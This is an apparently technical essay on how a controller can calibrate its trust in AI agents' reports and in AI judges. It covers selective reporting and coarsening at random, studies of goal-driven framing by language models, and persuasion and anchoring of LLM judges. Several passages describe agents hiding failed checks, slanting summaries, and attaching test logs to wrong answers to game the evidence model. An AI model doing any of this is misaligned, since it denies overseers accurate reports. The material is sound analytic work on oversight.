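Statisticians have a name, coarsening at random, for the condition under which the content of a message is enough. The sender knows the exact state of affairs w, but reports only that it lies in some set U. Coarsening at random requires that

$$P(\text{report }U\mid w)=P(\text{report }U\mid w')\quad\text{for all possible } w,w'\text{ in }U$$

In other words, the sender is equally likely to make the report in every state where it would be true. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, describe this as the condition for ignoring the difference between an event that someone has observed and one that has merely happened.

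The message "checks 1 and 2 passed" is true whether check 3 passed or failed. An agent that picks two checks at random sends it with probability 1/3 in both cases, so the condition holds. An agent that reports every pass and hides every failure sends it with probability 0 if check 3 passed and 1 if check 3 failed, so the condition does not hold.

In the Monty Hall problem, no habit of the host can satisfy the condition for both doors he might open. He always opens door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the condition would require him always to open door 3 when the car is behind door 1 as well. By the same argument, he would always have to open door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both. Grünwald and Halpern prove the same for any two possible reports that overlap, unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a version with a die. Someone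 who knows the roll reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", and tosses a coin when both are true. A reader who considers only the content of "1 to 4" would give a three a probability of 1/4, but over many rolls only 1/6 of those reports follow a three, so the reader's probabilities are miscalibrated even though every report is true.

Selection is always harmless when no two possible reports can both be true. Grünwald and Halpern show that no other arrangement guarantees this regardless of the sender's habits. A form on which the agent must enter all three results meets this condition, because exactly one of the eight possible forms is true of any program. The list of checks must be fixed before the agent sees any results, because otherwise the agent can choose which checks to put on the form.

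Selection is also harmless if someone chooses the question without regard to the facts. Grünwald and Halpern describe this as picking a sensor at random and then reading it. A controller that requests the result of check 2 and receives "passed" can use the full ratio of 1.8, because the agent did not choose which check to report.

Other arrangements satisfy coarsening at random only if the agent's choices are exactly balanced. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of three modules, and an agent that knows where it is names one clean module. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the two clean modules, "module 2 is clean" leaves the other two equally likely. But if it names module 3 whenever that module is clean, it says "module 2 is clean" only when the bug is in module 3. A controller that considers only the content still gives module 3 a probability of one half. Gill and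 Grünwald analyze the fair-coin mechanism in abstract form and conclude that cases like it will be very rare in practice. A controller should therefore not assume coarsening at random when an agent decides for itself what to mention.

### Several possible reporting rules

A controller rarely knows a sender's reporting rule, but it can assign probabilities to the possible ones. Let x be everything the sender knows, here the three check results, and let s be a reporting rule. The likelihood of a message is then a mixture:

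$$p(z\mid y)=\sum_s P(s\mid y)\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,P(z\mid x,s)$$

The inner sum covers the results the sender might have had, and the outer sum averages over the rules it might follow. The weight P(s|y) can depend on the outcome, since a sender may be more likely to hide failures when its program is bad.

Suppose a share λ of agents hides failures, whether their programs are good or bad, and the others pick two checks at random. The message "two checks passed" then has the ratio

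$$\mathrm{LR}(\lambda)=\frac{0.81-0.567\lambda}{0.25+0.125\lambda}$$

The ratio is 2.87 if 10% of agents hide failures and 1.68 if half of them do. It falls to 1 when about 81% do. Above that share, a report of two passes is evidence against the program.

An engineer who fits an evidence model on whole messages does not have to write out this mixture, because the log already reflects how the senders chose what to report. The classifier that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, fitted on messages from an agent that hides failures, would learn the correct ratio of 0.65. The incorrect ratio of 3.24 arises when an engineer builds the likelihood from the known accuracy of each check. A fitted model can make a similar error if the senders' reporting rule changes after the log ends. A model fitted while 10% of agents hid failures gives a probability of 0.74 after two passes. If every agent then starts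 to hide failures, the correct value is 0.39. This is a conditional shift, even though the programs and the checks have not changed.

### Why messages alone may not reveal the rule

It might seem that a controller could work out the reporting rule by watching enough messages. Suppose an agent runs one check on each program. Over thousands of programs, 60% of its messages report a pass, 10% report a failure, and 30% do not mention the check. Here are two explanations that fit these frequencies perfectly:

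| | Agent reports 70% of results, chosen at random | Agent reports every pass and a quarter of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that pass the check | 86% | 60% |
| Share of programs that are good | 89% | 25% |
| Probability of a good program after "passed" | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Probability of a good program after no mention | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Knowing the base rate would help to choose between the columns. If half of the programs are good, 70% of all programs pass the check, so the agent must be reporting six of every seven passes and one of every three failures. More messages would not help, since both columns predict the same messages at the same rates.

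That calculation assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the check result. An agent that wrote the program may know more about it and may report passes at different rates for good and bad programs. It could still report a pass in 60% of messages by reporting every pass by a good program and 60% of passes by bad ones, which gives "passed" a likelihood ratio of 3. Reporting 78% of passes by good programs and every pass by a bad one would produce the same share of messages, but a ratio of 1.4. Starting from even odds, the probability that the program is good after a "passed" message can therefore be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.75, even though the controller knows the base rate and the accuracy of the check.

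This is a known problem in the statistics of missing data, where the counterpart of coarsening at random is "missing at random". Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which shows that for any finite set of states and reports, any frequencies of the reports could come from a process that satisfies coarsening at random. The claim that selection is harmless therefore can't be refuted from the reports alone. Grünwald and Halpern add that the reader may know that the process that fits is false. In the Monty Hall problem, any record of opened doors is compatible with harmless selection if the car is never behind door 1, but the contestant has reason to reject that assumption.

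Two senders that differ only in their reporting rule can still produce the same messages at the same rates. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives an example that translates directly to agents. Suppose two agents each know three independent facts, and each fact is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. Both agents report all three facts, the first two, or only the first, each a third of the time. One agent chooses how many to report at random, regardless of what the facts are. The other also reports all three with probability 1/3 regardless of the facts, but if the third fact is favorable, it reports two facts with probability 1/2 and one with probability 1/6. If the third fact is unfavorable, it swaps those two probabilities.

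The two agents' messages have exactly the same distribution. But when the agent that chooses at random reports two facts, the hidden third fact is favorable half the time, whereas for the other agent it is favorable three quarters of the time. A reader who assumes random omission would still correctly estimate that the third fact is favorable in half of all cases. The reader goes wrong only when inferring the third fact from a particular message, which is the inference a controller needs.

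*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states that when the reason for an omission depends on what is missing, observed data cannot identify the quantities of interest without further assumptions. Morikawa and colleagues prove that some assumptions about the shape of the data are enough, such as that certain variables follow a normal distribution, but it is hard to see what would justify them for reviews written by language models. In practice, an engineer can instead gather more information by running check 3 on a sample of the programs for which the agent left it out, comparing messages with later test results, or reading a log of every check the agent ran.

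### How models present facts when they have a goal

The agents above follow simple rules that make the arithmetic easy. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests what language models do when they have a goal and a fixed set of facts. It contains 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight domains such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone faces a decision and an institution wants a particular outcome. In one, a family is comparing health insurance plans, and the insurer's enrollment program aims to sign up more families. Each scenario includes six facts that are treated as true, three that favor the institution's goal and three that count against it.

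Each model summarized the same facts, in the same shuffled order, under two instructions. The neutral one asked for a concise summary to support the decision, based only on the facts provided. The goal-directed one gave the model a role and an objective, such as increasing enrollment, but did not tell it how to pursue that objective. Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 configurations: GPT-5.4 and its Mini version, two Llama 3.1 models, and DeepSeek V4 and three Qwen3 models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They scored every summary on five measures and subtracted the neutral score from the goal-directed one:

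| Measure | What a positive change means | Lowest and highest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Coverage of favorable facts rises relative to adverse ones | −0.004 to 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | A larger share of the text goes to favorable facts | −0.028 to 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Favorable facts come before adverse ones more often | 0.035 to 0.171 | 0.106 |
| Specificity | The summary drops more of the numbers | −0.005 to 0.039 | 0.016 |
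| Framing | The wording favors the goal more | 0.146 to 0.305 | 0.202 |

The models moved favorable facts earlier and worded facts to suit the goal, but they hardly changed which facts they included. The change in ordering was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations, and the change in framing for all 12. The average ordering change of 0.106 means that the favorable fact came before the adverse one in about 11 more of every 100 pairs. Each mention of a fact has a framing score from −1 to 1, so the average change of 0.202 is equivalent to about one mention in five moving from neutral to favorable wording.

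In the insurance scenario, the neutral summary listed an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900. The goal-directed summary described it as "just $8,900" and presented the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net". It also included the claim that this restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. Limiting a model to true facts therefore did not fully stop it from inventing claims. The neutral summary also contained a judgment, since it ended with a warning that the plan's costs were unpredictable. The scores measure the shift between the two summaries, not how far either is from a balanced account.

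Selection did change a little. The share of summaries missing at least one of the six facts rose from 3.2% under the neutral instruction to 7.1% under a goal. Coverage fell slightly more for adverse facts (from 99.6% to 98.5%) than for favorable ones (from 99.3% to 98.9%). The largest change was in Llama 3.1 8B, which included 99.2% of adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 95.8% under a goal.

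The small selection effects in JANUS are weak evidence that agents in general will report everything they know. The models had little reason to leave anything out, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. An agent that condenses hundreds of test results has to omit most of them. Training can also target what an agent discloses. *Loyal Agents* (2026) optimizes disclosure on behalf of a legitimate principal, with truthful communication as the baseline.

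Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably more neutral. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4's average over the five measures from 0.064 to 0.114 but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.078 to 0.067. Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models.

Changes in wording affect a controller if its evidence model has learned to treat tone as evidence. Suppose neutral reviewers write in a reassuring tone about 60% of good programs and 20% of bad ones. A reassuring tone then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a good program, and a model fitted on these reviews will learn that ratio. If a new instruction leads the reviewers to sound reassuring about 90% of both good and bad programs, the true ratio falls to 1. A controller that starts at even odds will still raise its probability that the program is good to 0.75 on tone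 alone, when it should stay at 0.5.

The order of results can matter when a controller acts as soon as it is confident enough. If an agent sends its three check results one at a time, with the two passes first, a controller that ships at a probability of 0.75 reaches 0.76 after the second pass. It ships before it receives the failed third check, which would have lowered the probability to 0.39. Order would not matter if the controller multiplied the ratios of all the results before acting.

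Giannouris and colleagues also added a warning to the goal-directed instruction that told the model to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any. With the warning, the framing change fell from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only someone who controls the sender's instructions can use this remedy.

The neutral instruction told models to use only the provided facts and the goal-directed one did not, so some of the difference might come from that sentence. When Giannouris and colleagues removed it for the same two models, the ordering change shrank from 0.092 to 0.071 for Qwen and from 0.085 to 0.055 for Llama, but remained significant. The framing result barely changed.

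The scores depend on an AI judge, Qwen3 8B, which matched sentences to facts and rated their wording. In a manual audit of 600 decisions about whether a sentence contained a fact, the judge agreed with the human label 97.8% of the time, but most of those decisions were easy because the fact was absent. Of the 65 cases where a fact was present, the judge missed 11. On wording, it matched the human rating in 79 of 100 cases. It rated 33 of the 100 as favorable to the goal, and the human auditor agreed on 25 of those.

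The framing effect was considerably larger with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, rising from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The comparison gave no sign that the original judge treated text from its own model family differently.

Two annotators compared the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary came from which instruction. They judged the goal-directed summary to give a more favorable impression than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 7 of 50 on the low-scoring ones. High scores thus tend to identify text that people consider misleading. But the annotators could see all six facts and were judging how a reasonable recipient would react. Nobody measured what readers believed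 before and after seeing a summary, so JANUS provides no estimate of how far such wording moves a reader's probabilities. Estimating that would require experiments on readers.

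## How strongly framing moves AI models that judge messages

How far slanted wording like that in JANUS misleads a controller depends on what reads it. In many systems, another language model, usually called a judge, reads an agent's message first and returns a verdict or a score. The controller updates on this output instead of the text, so the evidence model must describe the combined behavior of the sender and the judge.

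Let x be the content of a message, such as an answer or a program, f its wording, and v the judge's verdict. The likelihood of the verdict is

$$p(v\mid y)=\sum_{x,f}P(x,f\mid y)\,P(v\mid x,f)$$

The first factor describes what senders write when the outcome is y, and the second describes how the judge responds. If the judge responds to wording, a change in how senders write changes how often it approves good and bad work. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones when the message contains only code, but 90% and 40% when the agent adds an explanation. Once every agent explains its code, the ratio of an approval (the approval rate for good programs divided by the rate for bad ones) falls from 4 to 2.25. The explanations carry no information here, because good and bad programs come with them equally often. The ratio falls only because the judge approves programs more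 readily when they come with an explanation.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated this effect by changing only the wording. Each item in their benchmark, JUPE, consists of an image, a question about it and a candidate answer. The judge receives the image but no reference answer, and rates the candidate as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the candidate answers, of which 84 were right and 96 wrong.

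Fourteen judges from five model families rated each answer alone and then with different explanations attached. Plain explanations were justifications of 80 to 100 words, written after the answer. Chains of thought were the reasoning the answering model produced along with its answer. GPT-5.4 mini created the persuasive explanations by rewriting that reasoning with each of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. One control explanation consisted of empty phrases that would fit any image, and another was borrowed from a different question.

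The table gives the average rejection rates. Cai and colleagues do not report likelihood ratios, so the ratios in the last two columns are calculated from their averages and do not describe any single judge. The acceptance ratio measures how strongly an acceptance favors the answer being right, and the rejection ratio measures how strongly a rejection favors it being wrong.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ratio of an acceptance | Ratio of a rejection |
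|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 1.24 | 2.36 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 1.24 | 2.44 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 1.25 | 2.37 |
| Empty phrases | 45.5% | 25.1% | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 1.80 | 1.38 |

When judges saw an explanation supporting the answer, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, a change that a team tracking accuracy alone would hardly notice.

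An evidence model fitted on answers without explanations is miscalibrated for both verdicts once explanations are added. With even prior odds, it gives an accepted answer a 0.57 probability of being right when the correct figure is 0.55, and a rejected answer a 0.65 probability of being wrong when the correct figure is 0.70. These errors are small partly because the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even without explanations. Some judges changed more than the average. For InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, plain explanations lowered the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from 1.39 to 1.06, so its acceptances gave almost no evidence that an answer was right.

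### Leniency and discriminability

A judge may reject fewer wrong answers because it has become more lenient, or because it has become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the judge forms an internal impression of how correct each answer looks, and accepts the answer if the impression exceeds a cut-off. The impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means a more lenient judge. Both follow from the two rejection rates:

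$$d'=z(R_{\text{wrong}})-z(R_{\text{right}}),\qquad c=\tfrac12\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}})+z(R_{\text{right}})\right]$$

R is the share of wrong or right answers that the judge rejects, and z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p below it. For the average rates without explanations, z(0.424) is −0.19 and z(0.233) is −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46.

Cai and colleagues computed c and discriminability for each judge. On average, c fell by 0.39 with plain explanations, 0.45 with chains of thought and 0.39 with persuasion. The 95% confidence intervals for these changes excluded zero, and c fell for 12 of the 14 judges. Mean discriminability rose by between 0.04 and 0.09, with intervals that included zero. The interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide relative to the starting value of about 0.54, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate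 loss or gain.

The two causes affect the likelihood ratios differently. If d′ stays at 0.54 and only c falls by 0.39, the ratio for an acceptance drops from 1.33 to 1.21 and the ratio for a rejection rises from 1.82 to 2.13. Acceptances become weaker evidence and rejections stronger, as with the lenient reviewer described earlier. If c stays the same and d′ is halved, both ratios move toward 1, to 1.15 for an acceptance and 1.35 for a rejection. The averages in the table show the first pattern.

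An engineer can correct a pure criterion shift by refitting on new outcomes. The judge still separates right from wrong answers as well as before, so new counts of the right and wrong answers it accepts and rejects give correct likelihood ratios for the new criterion. If the judge also reports a graded score, the engineer can move the cut-off back to where it was. Refitting can't restore lost discriminability, because the judge's output no longer contains the missing information. The refitted probabilities would be calibrated again, but closer to the base rate than before the loss.

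However, refitting does not make a lenient yes-or-no judge as useful as a stricter one. If half the answers are right, the average judge rejects 33% of them all when answers come without explanations and 21% when they come with plain explanations. Each rejection is stronger evidence in the second case, but the controller receives fewer rejections.

### Which explanations and which judges

The controls suggest that judges respond to support for the particular answer rather than to the presence of text. Empty phrases made them slightly stricter, and explanations from another question made them much stricter, even toward right answers. Variation between runs explains only a small part of the main effect. Judges accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when those answers came with a supporting explanation, compared with 10% when they came with empty phrases.

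Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats reduced rejection by 15.2 points, and an information-dense style reduced it by 14.4. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss much of this effect.

Persuasive explanations also swayed the judges on questions they could usually answer themselves. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly, yet persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On another set, about objects in photographs, rejection fell from 73.0% to 57.5% with plain explanations, and to 50.3% when a red box marked the object that the answer named, although the box showed only where the object was, not whether it was the right one.

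Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two judges that did not follow the pattern on the main set. It rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 67.7% with plain explanations. Its criterion moved by about the same small amount whether the text supported the answer or consisted of empty phrases. Cai and colleagues ran every judge at its lowest available reasoning setting, which was "low" for Pro and "minimal" for the other Gemini models, so extra reasoning may account for some of Pro's resistance. But in a separate test, asking judges to reason before the verdict did not remove the effect.

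The other exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came with plain explanations. Its d′ rose by 0.50, and its rates imply that the likelihood ratio of an acceptance rose from 1.08 to 1.35. A controller that discounted every explained answer would therefore adjust in the wrong direction for Luna. But on the photographs, Luna too became more willing to accept wrong answers with explanations, so its resistance may depend on the task.

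Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's prompt on ten judges. The most effective one told the judge to be conservative in accepting answers, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with persuasive explanations alone. The second told the judge to work out its own answer first, which raised rejection by 13%. The effects varied widely between judges. For example, the conservative instruction raised rejection by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

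JUPE's main format separates the answer from the explanation, whereas an agent's message usually combines them. In the main format, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging the answer and explanation made the increase larger, at 0.20 to 0.23.

### Persuasive phrases and confident prose

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI judges respond to added sentences that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and human annotators checked them. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without sentences in one of seven persuasive styles. These styles included flattering the judge, saying that an expert had checked the work, and claiming that the judge had approved similar reasoning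 before.

Of the framing styles tested, an appeal to consistency had the strongest effect. On one benchmark it raised the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. Combining techniques had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, the appeal to consistency raised scores by 1.6 to 3.4% on its own and by 5.8 to 10.6% when combined with a sentence that appealed to the judge's identity as a logical model. When the same judge compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, adding the appeal to one solution raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%.

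Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but persuasion raised GPT-4o's scores in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and lowered them in the other 28. Claiming that most people agree with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6 to 6.5%. Hwang and colleagues average each technique's effect over only the cases in which the score rose, so their averages overstate the gain a sender could expect.

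Two remedies were tested on Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some techniques, including the appeal to consistency, but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge included the persuasive claims in its justification.

Every solution in this experiment was wrong, so the results do not give a likelihood ratio. If the same sentences raise the scores of correct solutions equally, a controller can refit its thresholds. If they raise only the scores of wrong solutions, the scores have lost information. An experiment can tell these cases apart only if it includes both correct and wrong answers, as JUPE does.

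Framing applied across a whole document also changes AI ratings. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper along six dimensions of style, once in a "positive" and once in a "negative" direction. For novelty, for instance, rewriting in the positive direction meant stating supported claims more assertively, and the negative direction meant stating them more cautiously. Five AI reviewers then rated the manuscripts. The table shows the average change in overall rating from the original. A rating of 6 or more counts as a weak accept.

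| What the rewrite changes | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The last three rows show why both directions matter. Ratings rose slightly for either version, so rewriting itself accounts for some of the gain, and the difference between the versions is a better measure of framing. For the emphasis on evidence, the share of weak accepts differed by 13 percentage points between versions. Cautious claims lowered ratings more than bold claims raised them, so models can penalize honest caution.

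The effects depended on which model judged the text and which model rewrote it. Averaged over the six dimensions, the negative versions lost 0.29 to 0.37 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge but almost nothing when GPT-5.5 was. When the rewriters applied all six positive changes at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's only 0.03.

Li and colleagues also found that low initial AI ratings tended to rise after a paper was rewritten, while high ones tended to fall. Some of this would happen even if style had no effect, because a noisy reviewer's unusually low or high rating is likely to be followed by a more typical one. The order of the dimensions was similar for papers that people had rated well and badly, and neither group was consistently more sensitive to rewriting. This pattern resembles a change in leniency, although human ratings only roughly measure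 a paper's quality.

A strict prompt, intended as a remedy, required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation. It lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effect of framing. The average gap between the two versions of evidence framing rose from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

The rewriters had instructions to preserve methods, results and reported values, but automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels and code. The rewriters could also change tables and captions. Some of the differences may therefore reflect clearer or altered content as well as rhetoric.

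### A judge that sees an earlier score

A judge also responds to other information in the prompt besides the message. Many systems send work back for revision and keep the previous score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score pulls the next one toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was a random number below 4 and so contained no information about the text.

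Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown this record. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their acceptance rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The effect was only 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B and was indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1 8B. It was also much weaker for code review (0.05 points on average) than for summaries, factual answers and creative writing (0.28 to 0.34), so it is less of a worry for the program example.

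The presence of an earlier score seemed to matter more than its size. For one creative text, GPT-4.1 put a probability of 0.93 on a score of 5 without the record. With the record, it put almost all its probability on 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The record also contained an attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 human-labeled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. Among 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it judged them without the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw that label. Among 219 other messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a false earlier label. A controller that shows a model an earlier label therefore gets a second judgment that partly depends on the first.

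A warning to disregard the metadata worked for the compliance messages but not for summary scoring. With the warning, GPT-4.1 judged 74.4% of the compliance messages correctly whether or not it saw a false label. When the task was to score one summary, a record of an old score lowered the new score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, and step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Removing the old score from the prompt avoids the problem if the judge does not need it.

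### Inferring a style and correcting for it

A good reader would neither ignore the wording nor take it at face value, but would work out how this sender tends to write and adjust for it. Suppose a patient reports terrible pain. An accurate reporter says this in 60% of emergencies and 10% of other cases, a ratio of 6. A patient who exaggerates says it in 90% and 75%, a ratio of 1.2. If earlier messages have made the reader 80% sure that this patient exaggerates, the correct ratio is

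$$\frac{0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.60}{0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.10}=\frac{0.84}{0.62}\approx1.35$$

A reader who starts from even odds should raise the probability of an emergency to 0.58. A reader who recognizes the exaggeration but forgets to adjust for it would raise it to 0.86.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open language models on this kind of task. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. A simulated patient described the symptoms of one of 100 cases over several turns, and either reported them accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or clung to a self-diagnosis. After each stage of the conversation, the model gave probabilities for which of these four styles the patient was using and for four levels of urgency, from routine to emergency. The true urgency did not depend on the style.

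The strongest models recognized the style fairly well. By the middle of the conversation they gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, while the smallest models stayed much closer to guessing. But their errors about urgency remained roughly flat as the messages accumulated, and the models that recognized the style best were not reliably the best at judging urgency. When Samanta and colleagues added the model's own best guess about the style to the urgency question, several of the medium and large models improved. Those models had useful information about the sender that they did not use unprompted. A designer can therefore ask for the style first and include the answer in the next question, though this did not help reliably across models.

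Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the cases labeled urgent, often by calling them emergencies. Correcting for exaggeration would not fix a model that already makes extreme judgments on plain reports.

In a second task, models judged who was at fault in 100 personal conflicts posted on Reddit. A simulated poster told each story neutrally, with self-blame or with self-justification. The style made no clear difference to how well the models' final verdicts matched the Reddit community's. During the conversations, however, the models disputed warranted blame in 6 to 20% of turns when posters blamed themselves, compared with at most 5% for the other styles.

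Taking part in the conversation affected the models' judgments more than the poster's style did. Models that talked with the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault than models that read the same facts as a plain sequence. Larger models corrected much of this bias as more evidence arrived, but smaller ones tended to keep it. An evidence model fitted on judges that read finished transcripts may therefore be miscalibrated for judges that question the sender directly.

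## Senders who adapt to the evidence model

A coding agent can attach a test log, a record of the tests it ran, to its answer. Suppose that in past cases a log accompanied 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A log then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a controller that starts from even odds gives an answer with a log a 0.8 probability of being right. The controller accepts more of the answers that come with logs, which gives agents a reason to add logs to wrong answers too. If a share a of the wrong answers that used to lack a log now come with one, the ratio becomes

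$$\mathrm{LR}(a)=\frac{0.8}{0.2+0.8a}$$

When half of them add a log, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and an answer with a log is right only 57% of the time. When three quarters do, the ratio is 1 and a log carries no information. Beyond that point, a log is evidence against the answer. The controller's use of the log caused this conditional shift, while the tasks and the share of right answers stayed the same.

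An agent that knows how the controller works may deliberately add logs to wrong answers, but training can produce the same habit without any intent. If developers reward an agent for the probability the controller assigns, training reinforces whatever raises that probability, including a log on a wrong answer. Developers can also favor the habit when they choose among agents. Suppose two prompts each produce right answers half the time, but wrong answers come with a log in 20% of cases under the first and 80% under the second. The original evidence model gives their answers average probabilities of 0.50 and 0.68. The second prompt even scores higher than one with the original logging habits that is right 60% of the time, which averages 0.54. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring prompt therefore picks the one that puts logs on most of its wrong answers, and a search for deceptive intent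 would not reveal the problem.

### Refitting against a moving target

The obvious response is to refit the model on new outcomes, but a new model also changes what pays off for senders. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the data they are about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each refit finds the parameters with the lowest expected loss ℓ on the data that the previous model produced:

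$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it produces returns the same model. Its probabilities then match the outcomes that occur while it is in use.

To apply this to test logs, suppose that half of all answers are right, and that the controller initially gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being right with a log and 0.2 without one. The gap between these probabilities is what a sender gains by adding a log. Suppose also that the share of wrong answers without a log that add one equals this gap, so 60% of them do. Refitting the controller then gives probabilities of 0.54 with a log and 0.38 without. Because the gap is now only 0.16, fewer senders add logs, and the next refit widens it to 0.48. The swings shrink with further refits until the gap settles at 0.35, with probabilities of 0.63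 and 0.28.

If senders respond twice as strongly, refitting never settles. At first, senders add a log to every wrong answer. The refitted model then gives answers with a log a 0.44 probability of being right and answers without one a probability of 1. Senders stop adding logs under that model, so the next refit restores the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Each model fits its own data exactly but becomes wrong as soon as the controller uses it, because senders change their behavior in response.

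Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss and the senders meet certain conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere, so that the best fit is sharply defined. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. A unit change in the parameters may shift the data by at most ε, measured as the smallest average distance the cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is below γ/β, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. They also give examples in which refitting fails when any one of these conditions does not hold. In the log example, the corresponding factor near the stable point is about 0.7 for the milder response and 1.5 for the stronger one.

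These conditions are hard to meet for agent messages. A neural network that reads text does not generally have a convex loss. The theorem also requires a given model to produce the same data whenever it is in use, which fails if senders learn gradually or a vendor replaces them. With finite data, the proof requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features, so it offers little practical assurance for a model that reads whole reviews.

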